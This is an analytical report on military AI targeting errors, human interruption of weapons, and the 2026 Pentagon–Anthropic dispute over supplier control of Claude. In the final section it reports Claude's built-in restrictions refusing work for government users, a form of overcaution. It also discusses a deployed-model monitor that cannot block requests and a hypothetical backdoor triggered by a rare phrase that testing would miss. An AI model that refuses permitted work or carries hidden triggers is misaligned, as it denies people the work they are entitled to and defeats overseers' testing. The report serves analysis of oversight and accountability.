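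Chance could also explain part of the change. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Random variation could easily have produced the difference between the two rates even if the true risk per strike had stayed the same.

A correct detection can still lead to disaster, as in one strike in Syria. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, recounts that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, who lost an arm in the attack, said that he and the two men killed were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

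If Barakat's account is true, the vision model correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of object recognition would have scored this as a success. The mistake was to treat the vehicle as hostile, and nothing published so far establishes how much the software contributed to that judgement.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender as a system that the military used to identify people in Gaza for assassination (Fortune, 2024). Their account relied on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

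According to the text reproduced by iSideWith, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. Based on that result, about two weeks into the war, the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender's lists.

The reported check covered 300 names, so the margin of error on a 90% result would be only about three and a half percentage points either way. But the staff were checking whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which does not by itself make someone a lawful target. They also relied on their own judgement to decide who was affiliated, probably using intelligence similar to what the software had used. The sample came from the first weeks of the war, so it is no evidence of how accurate Lavender was later in the war.

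An error rate of 10% means 1,000 wrong names in every 10,000, so much depended on the human review. In the extract in Longreads (2024), one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. That check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man marked because of his name or a loose connection to a militant group.

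The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the software's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). In a response quoted in The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. The two accounts could both be true, since the military was describing what analysts are supposed to do and the officers were describing what they did.

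RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a London defence institute, concluded that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the systems, but judged that the military's use of AI had been more about speed than accuracy. The 90% figure is therefore an allegation by anonymous insiders, though a detailed one. Even if it is right, it applies only to the names on a list, and a strike can also fail because the named person isn't in the building or because many other people are inside.

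### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Many AI-guided drones in Ukraine use the software only for the last part of the flight. A pilot picks the target, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link. The software has more difficulty finding targets by itself. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer whose company Aero Center makes drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is one maker's estimate with no stated sample, but a company has little commercial reason to understate what such software can do.

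A high hit rate would be compatible with this estimate. Suppose 100 camouflaged vehicles are within range. The software recognises 45, drones reach 40 of them, and 32 of those drones hit. The maker could truthfully advertise a hit rate of 80%, although the drones hit only 32% of the vehicles. Neither percentage would include any tractors that the drones attacked by mistake.

American drones have had similar trouble. Manson reports that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the US is developing. Engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and trained them on images of Chinese ships, and the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. But the software was difficult to fit to many different drones, and the algorithms arrived late. The US also tried out a rudimentary version of one of these drones, Goalkeeper, in Ukraine.

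*As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US Army sent nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East after the war with Iran began. Lee adds that the same drones had already been used extensively in Ukraine, which has downed more than 1,000 Iranian-made Shahed attack drones. To turn that count into a success rate, an analyst would need to know how many interceptors Ukraine launched and which weapon brought down each Shahed.

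A buyer may also knowingly accept lower reliability for a lower price. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Lee that a drone that navigates by camera is probably less reliable than a Tomahawk cruise missile but costs a fraction as much. An army that can afford many more drones than missiles may destroy more targets with the drones, though more of them will also miss and land elsewhere.

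### Maven and Claude in the campaign against Iran

The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Pentagon data cited in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson describes a more limited role, in which the language models sped up the steps leading to a decision but did not find targets in images.

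The other published numbers also measure volume. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. Manson also warned that the ability to cross-check targets was quietly eroding. CSIS is more optimistic, writing that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". It does not cite an error rate for the strikes, which would test that claim.

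### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission found that two cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other death counts are higher. Just Security, a legal journal, gives at least 165, and a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports of at least 175.

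A preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible for the strike on the Iranian school and that the cause was out-of-date intelligence, according to Just Security. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and has insisted that humans approved the strike. His statement confirms that AI was used during the campaign, but not what it did in this strike.

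The more detailed account of AI's role comes from anonymous sources involved in the internal review. They told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. They said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

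CNN's sources said that the target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials chose to ignore them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school. If these accounts are accurate, the necessary information was available and the people working on the target list didn't act on it.

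Nobody has established whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Planners working by hand from the same records could have made the same mistake. But EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and a slower process would have given someone more time to look at a recent photograph. The full investigation might settle this. Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to delay its release until after the November midterm elections, and the Pentagon had not announced a date.

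Maven's published accuracy figures have little bearing on Minab. The reported error was in a database entry about what the building was used for. A vision model could have recognised every building perfectly without correcting that entry, and a programme that monitored only object recognition would have recorded no failure.

### More accurate, or more errors?

Targeting should become more accurate if software gathers the data and analysts use the time they save to study each target. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before such software people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. Manson reports that Maven's models also began to pick out people whom human screeners had missed in video footage, and the same ability could reveal a civilian near a target. Some targeting experts want automated checks against public maps,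 The Decoder reports, which might have flagged the school in Minab.

But commanders can also use the time they save to strike more targets. According to CSIS, the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran were ten times what was possible before Maven. The table applies that tenfold increase to invented error rates.

| | Strikes a day | Error rate | Wrong targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 100 | 10% | 10 |
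| With it, at half the error rate | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| With it, at a tenth of the error rate | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

In the second row, the software halves the error rate, but wrong strikes become five times as common because there are ten times as many strikes. An official and a critic could each truthfully cite one of these results. To keep the daily number of errors from rising with that many strikes, the error rate would have to fall by 90%.

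The daily count may exaggerate the harm if the total number of targets is fixed. A force that will strike the same 13,000 targets makes fewer mistakes with a lower error rate, whether it takes 38 days or a year. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether faster targeting leads commanders to strike things they would otherwise have left alone. Alleged strikes in Somalia more than doubled, but the rules changed at about the same time.

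The public evidence supports the claim about numbers somewhat better. The rise in volume is well documented, and no source discussed here reports that the error rate fell by anything like 90%. But the claim also needs a count of errors, and the count for Iran is incomplete. In a Senate hearing in April 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand cited press reports that strikes had hit 22 schools. As with the unequal checking of strikes described earlier, such a figure includes only the errors that someone discovered, and it doesn't separate out the strikes in which AI played a part.

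A proper test would need the following data:

- a log for every strike of what the AI recommended and what people changed
- the total number of nominations, approvals and strikes
- ground truth for a random sample of strikes and of rejected nominations, collected by people outside the programme
- a comparable set of targets that analysts chose without the software, under the same rules of engagement

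Evaluators would need to check about 430 strikes made with the software and 430 made without it to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one, at the usual 5% significance level. That total is equal to less than 7% of the number of strikes in the Iran campaign. Telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one would require about 2,300 strikes in each group.

The comparison group is harder to obtain, because there may now be few American units that plan strikes without Maven. Evaluators could instead take a random sample of past nominations, mix in sites that nobody nominated, and ask analysts who haven't seen them before to judge them all by hand from the data available at the time. That would compare the two methods on the same cases. Evaluators would still need to establish which judgments were correct, and American investigators can't easily visit sites in Iran. Satellite images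 could confirm that a missile hit the intended building, but they wouldn't always show what people had been using it for.

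## Who can stop a system, and when does stopping work?

People at several levels can stop a military system, from the operator who aborts one missile to the officials who can ban a weapon. An operator can prevent a mistaken attack only if there is time to notice the mistake, decide to abort, send the order and have the weapon break off before it strikes. With faster weapons, people have to exercise most of their control before launch, by limiting where and when the weapon may act and what it may act against. Stopping a system can also leave forces less protected. After US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, commanders took away the batteries' authority to fire, and with it much of their ability to intercept ballistic missiles.

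### Five levels of interruption

The times in this table are rough, and a war can shorten or stretch all of them.

| What stops | Who decides | What they must know | How long it takes | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engagement | The operator or the officer directing fire | That this target is wrong | Seconds | Too little time, a jammed link, or a weapon with no abort function |
| One system | Its crew | That the system is unreliable now, and what they lose by switching it off | Seconds to minutes | Too much trust in the system, or an attack in progress |
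| Use in one place, period or role | A commander | Where the errors occur, and how badly the force needs the system there | Minutes to days | Fault reports that never arrive, or units out of contact |
| A software version | The programme office | Which versions have the fault, and whether an older one is safer | Days for an order to stop, months for a tested replacement | No safe version to go back to |
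| Approval for the weapon | The officials who gave it, or their superiors | Whether the fault lies in the design or in one unit's use of it | Months, if they wait for an inquiry | No set procedure, or urgent military need |

Stopping a single engagement can depend on choosing the right brevity code, a short standard phrase that US forces use on the radio. *Appendix A Multiservice Tactical Brevity Codes*, a Navy training text, defines "hold fire" as an emergency order to stop firing at a target and destroy any missiles already in flight. The list of codes on the wiki Master Arms defines "cease fire" as an order to stop firing but let missiles already in the air complete the intercept. "Cease fire" is therefore the wrong order when an officer sees a missile heading for a friendly jet, because the missile would continue.

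A crew can switch off its own system on suspicion alone, but it immediately loses the system's protection. A commander can impose narrower restrictions, such as banning automatic fire along the route that friendly aircraft take home. To use these restrictions well, the commander needs fault reports from more than one unit.

A programme office can order every unit to stop using a software version within days, but replacing that version takes longer. The Pentagon's test director, DOT&E, records that the user test of one new Patriot software build began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013, after a second round of checks that the changes hadn't broken anything. Going back to an older version is quicker, but this only works if that version lacks the fault and can still deal with current threats.

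Even a simple fix takes time to reach everyone. The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation* (2022) concerns a helicopter accident on the carrier Abraham Lincoln on 31 August 2021, in which a maintenance tool was a suspected cause. The Navy issued a warning about the tool within two weeks and ordered a modification on 7 December. When the report came out the next year, the Navy had collected 78% of the tools.

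If officials wait for a full inquiry before withdrawing approval for a weapon, the war may end before they act. The main fighting in Iraq in 2003 lasted about 30 days. The British inquiry into the first Patriot shootdown took 12 months, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, partly because investigators had trouble with the format of the American data. To act in time, an authority has to suspend a weapon on incomplete evidence and review the decision later.

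### The stopping chain

Each of these interruptions requires four steps: someone detects a problem, someone with authority decides to stop, the order reaches the weapon or its users, and the weapon stops. Suppose an autonomous drone selects what its software labels a military truck and needs ten seconds to reach it. The operator watching needs five seconds to see that the target is a bus, and six more to decide to call off the attack. The order needs two seconds to arrive, and the drone needs another two to turn away. The four steps take 15 seconds in total, but the drone hits the bus after ten.

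A better radio would not have saved the bus, because the operator would still have needed 11 seconds to detect the problem and decide what to do, even if the order had arrived instantly and the drone had turned at once. With the existing radio and drone, detection and decision together would have had to take less than six seconds.

The same chain is much more useful against a series of attacks. Suppose the drone carries six small munitions and begins a new attack every ten seconds. An operator who starts reacting when the first attack begins is too late to save the first target, but interrupts the second attack halfway and prevents the other four. If the operator notices nothing until the first explosion, the order takes effect 25 seconds after the start, when the drone has already hit two targets, and still saves the other four.

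Five seconds is an optimistic detection time for someone who has watched an uneventful screen all night. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, quotes the question in *Patriot Wars* and considers people very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails.

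Stopping can also fail because the decision to stop comes too late. Late on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, but the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

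The two aircrews recognised the error within seconds, but they had no control over the ship's weapons. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The watch team also didn't know that the ship's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had failed, because nobody had properly reported its faults up the chain of command. The Navy later found that the related software problem also affected other types of ship. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the automated combat system on these ships.

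### Limits set before launch

Commanders can make a weapon safer, even if nobody could stop it in time after launch, by setting limits beforehand on what it can do. For example, a commander might send a drone to find an enemy radar inside a box ten kilometres on each side. Suppose the drone's software mistakes one kind of farm vehicle for a radar truck, and the district has one such vehicle for every five square kilometres. The box then contains about 20 vehicles that the drone might attack by mistake. A box three kilometres on each side would contain about two.

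A time limit helps because vehicles move. If another four farm vehicles drive into the larger box every hour, a half-hour flight exposes two more of them to attack, and a ten-minute flight exposes fewer than one on average. A limit on target type could protect them all. If the drone may attack only vehicles that are emitting radar signals, it won't attack the farm vehicles however long it flies.

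These limits work without anyone detecting, deciding or transmitting anything during the flight, but they make the drone less useful. The radar may be outside the smaller box, or its crew may have switched it off. The limits can also fail. An enemy who sends false satellite-navigation signals could lead the drone out of its box while its computer still calculates that it is inside.

The Department of Defense already requires limits on time and area in Directive 3000.09. The area limit is fairly new. The earlier text limited only the duration of an engagement, and the new wording also leaves room for other operational constraints, as Scharre (2023) points out in notes on the directive for CNAS. An article in War on the Rocks argues for dropping the phrase "human in the loop", because it implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons don't have. On this view, the important human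 judgement is the one made before launch, especially in a war without reliable communications. This is reasonable for an artillery shell, which lands within a minute or two, but less convincing for a drone that searches for hours, because the situation below may change after the judgement.

### When an enemy jams the link

Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure in autonomous weapons. A weapon needs instructions for what to do when its communications link fails, and any instruction will be dangerous in some situations.

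| Response | Where it makes sense | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The drone has enough fuel and a safe route | The enemy can send every drone home by jamming it, and friendly air defences may shoot at an aircraft that cannot identify itself |
| Hold and wait | The interruption is short and the airspace is quiet | The drone uses up its fuel and is an easy target |
| Continue the mission | An operator has already chosen a fixed military target | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians arrive |
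| Deactivate itself | The drone is over open sea or empty land | Over a town, it may fall on people or leave explosives behind |

Whether a system should shut itself down depends more on the setting than on the type of machine. Shutting down may be the best choice for a drone over the sea, but a ship's missile defence that shuts down whenever an enemy jams it would leave the crew unprotected just when an attack is likely.

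"Continue" also covers two very different behaviours. The Ukrainian drones described earlier keep flying towards a target that a pilot has picked. A drone that went on to look for new targets by itself would be far harder to predict. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 addressed this risk for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If such a weapon lost its link, it was not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule doesn't correct mistakes made before the link was lost. If the pilot picked a bus by mistake, they can't abort the attack once the link is jammed.

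A commander can combine the responses. For instance, a drone could wait two minutes, then return, and come down in a chosen empty area if its fuel runs low. The commander must choose the sequence for each mission and keep it secret, because an enemy who knows it can exploit it.

### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Patriot batteries went to Iraq and neighbouring countries in 2003 to defend against ballistic missiles. They also had permission to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A slow operator therefore misses a shot in semi-automatic mode but fails to stop an unwanted one in automatic mode. An operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode.

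Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley writes that the Army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to trust and rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War.

#### The Tornado

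Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second one began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an identification query and got no response. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed its pilot and navigator instantly.

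The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found a long series of contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many models available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

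Coalition aircraft answered such queries automatically, using a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery's encrypted IFF equipment was working, but the Tornado's was not, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry judged that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

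The crew could also have waited before firing. The inquiry concluded that if they had, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If the symbol had been correct, they could have been killed while they waited. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, with no negligence.

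#### Launchers on standby

In the next friendly-fire incident, on 24 March, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked on to the jet, according to the Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. No Americans were hurt.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. Patriot could still track and classify targets, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

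#### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to their carrier. According to the official summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and notified its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators at the other sites more confident. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

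Hawley gives a different account of both the error and the order. He says electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, with no missile or aircraft behind it. The tactical director at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

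The official summary did not explain how the operators had confused a plane with a much faster missile. Hawley's account is more persuasive because it does explain this, and because his laboratory studied the shootdowns for the Army with access to the inquiry reports. If he is right, interference could have misled both batteries, so their reports were not independent evidence. The standby order also created a danger, because the switch commanders used to add a human check could also launch a missile when the system was in automatic mode.

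Aborting was still possible after launch. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the official summary didn't specify how.

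#### After the second shootdown

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", in Hawley's words. Patriot units did not fire again in that phase of the war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

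The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, still judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to a sky crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

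The Army had received earlier warnings. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but that this finding was never included in the crews' training. The Defense Science Board likewise noted that the encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many exercises. In both cases the problem was detected before the war, but a later step in the response failed.

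### Should a number decide?

A stop threshold would leave fewer of these decisions to commanders, but setting one is difficult, first because someone must decide what to count. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units were shootdowns of friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, which Hawley calls unacceptable. As a share of coalition sorties, the rate was about one in 20,000. The 18% is also very uncertain because there were so few engagements. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, so a commander could not have determined from the record alone whether the system was slightly or disastrously unreliable.

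A count is easier to use than a rate when errors are rare and severe. The rule might be that after one friendly aircraft is lost, no battery may fire automatically until a senior officer has reviewed the cause. That rule would have taken effect ten days before White's death, but it would also have weakened the defence while Iraq still had missiles to fire.

How much harm this does depends on the threat. Suppose 1,000 friendly flights pass a battery every day, each with two people on board and a one in 20,000 chance of being shot down. Leaving the battery on would kill an average of 0.1 people a day. If every missile it intercepts would have killed ten people, the battery saves more lives than it takes when it intercepts more than one missile every 100 days. Switching it off would lead to more than three additional deaths a day if a missile came every three days, but would save an average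 of three lives in a month with no missiles. The battery's error rate is the same in both cases, so a threshold based only on that rate would lead to the wrong decision in one of them.

This is the best reason to leave the decision to commanders, who can weigh the threat and choose something milder than switching the system off. They might require semi-automatic mode, or forbid fire at one class of target. They can still choose badly. If commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by banning fire at anti-radiation missiles, the F/A-18 would still have been lost, because Patriot had classified it as a ballistic missile. A rule that shuts the system down at a fixed error threshold has other problems. An enemy could use decoys to provoke errors until the system shut down, and a unit that will lose its system after one more reported error has a reason not to report it.

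The argument for numerical thresholds is that commanders under fire can overlook a problem that has built up slowly. The Gettysburg's IFF and data link had been failing for weeks. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote afterwards that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group, according to Marine Corps Times. A threshold set in calmer conditions could have forced that assessment. It could have been based on how many hours IFF had been out of order, which sailors can count without the many checked outcomes needed to measure an error rate. The rule might have been that if IFF is unreliable, the ship needs a second source of identification before it fires at anything near the carrier. That rule would slow the ship's response in a real missile attack, so the captain would need the power to suspend it and a duty to record why.

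Several of the frameworks described earlier set a condition for stopping a system, but none sets a common error rate at which to stop. Britain's JSP 936 comes closest to a numerical trigger, with compulsory project targets and a rule on taking a system out of use when it behaves outside acceptable bounds.

A British project could connect those two requirements itself. It could set the bounds as numbers, with different ones for heavy and light attack, and name the officer who must respond when the system breaches them. That officer might have an hour to withdraw the system, restrict it, or sign a written reason for keeping it in use. Commanders would still decide, but they could no longer avoid the decision by not noticing the problem. Signing could become routine, as approving targets did for the hurried analysts. To make that less likely, the project could limit how many times in a row an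 officer may sign before the decision passes to someone more senior.

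## Can the supplier of a model watch it or switch it off?

A supplier can watch a model or switch it off if the model runs on computers the supplier controls. Once armed forces run their own copy on an isolated network, the supplier can do neither, though it still shapes every new version. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was partly about how much this remaining influence matters. Two federal courts ruled on the dispute under different laws, one in favour of each side. Contracts can settle many such questions in advance, but defence buyers are still working out what to put in them.

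### Whose computer runs the model

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Whoever runs the computer that holds the file receives every request and returns every answer. They can also keep logs, swap the file for a newer one or turn the computer off.

Developers train a model to decline some requests. This training is in the weights, so its effects carry over to every copy of the model. The host can also run separate filters that check requests and answers and block some of them. The table compares three common arrangements, though a contract can change the details.

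| | Supplier's own service | Government cloud | Isolated classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | The supplier can record requests, within the contract's limits | The customer and the cloud operator hold them, and the supplier sees what they share | They stay on the network |
| Updates | The supplier can change versions on its own schedule | The customer can test a new version before accepting it | Someone brings in a new file after testing |
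| Refusals | From training, and from filters the supplier can adjust at any time | From training, and from any filters the parties agree on | From training, and from any filters the customer chooses to run |
| Withdrawal | The supplier can cut off access at once | The supplier can end the licence but needs the cloud operator to disable the copy | The supplier can only withhold support and new versions |

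Claude has a commercial version and a national security version, Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how they differ. The commercial version has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each request a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the requests.

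In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, ran into refusals because it was using the commercial version of Anthropic's model. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. On an isolated network, Anthropic would have learned of such refusals only if someone had told it.

### The limits on use and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic's terms for defence work were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see whether the defence department kept to them.

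In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The department wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses", a condition its January 2026 strategy extended to AI contracts in general. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also warned that, if used for surveillance, Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

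On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running in Maven.

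Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael objected to the company's terms and to its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press. He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

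Michael's most practical complaint was that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. Still, if Michael's account of the meeting is right, a commander who needed an exception during an attack would have had to call Anthropic and wait for an answer.

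### Could Anthropic disable a deployed model?

Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's executives replied in sworn declarations that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the department has deployed it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and the cloud providers test before approving. In an April filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company again denied having any kind of "kill switch".

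This evidence comes from a company with billions of dollars at stake, but the department, which controls the systems, offered nothing to contradict it. The department's position also changed. On 17 March, Michael still said that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he spoke only of the risk from new versions, and the department's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

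Their remaining concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude in a way that tests would miss. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry is reasonable in principle. Testers who try 3,000 ordinary requests will easily notice a model that refuses one in ten, but they will probably miss a model that fails only when a request contains a particular rare phrase. But any supplier's model could be tampered with in this way, and the department conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

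### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the department had designated it under two statutes. One of them, a 2010 law, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under that law. It held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

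On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It rests on a 2018 law that the majority read as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On that reading, the company's motives don't matter. The majority answered the point about the kill switch by reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.

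Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion and deception, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Bot Mutiny adds that she foresaw that the next supplier would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

Before ruling, the D.C. Circuit asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. On the evidence, Anthropic could do so before delivery but not afterwards. The two rulings are compatible on that point but conflict over motive. The California court found retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

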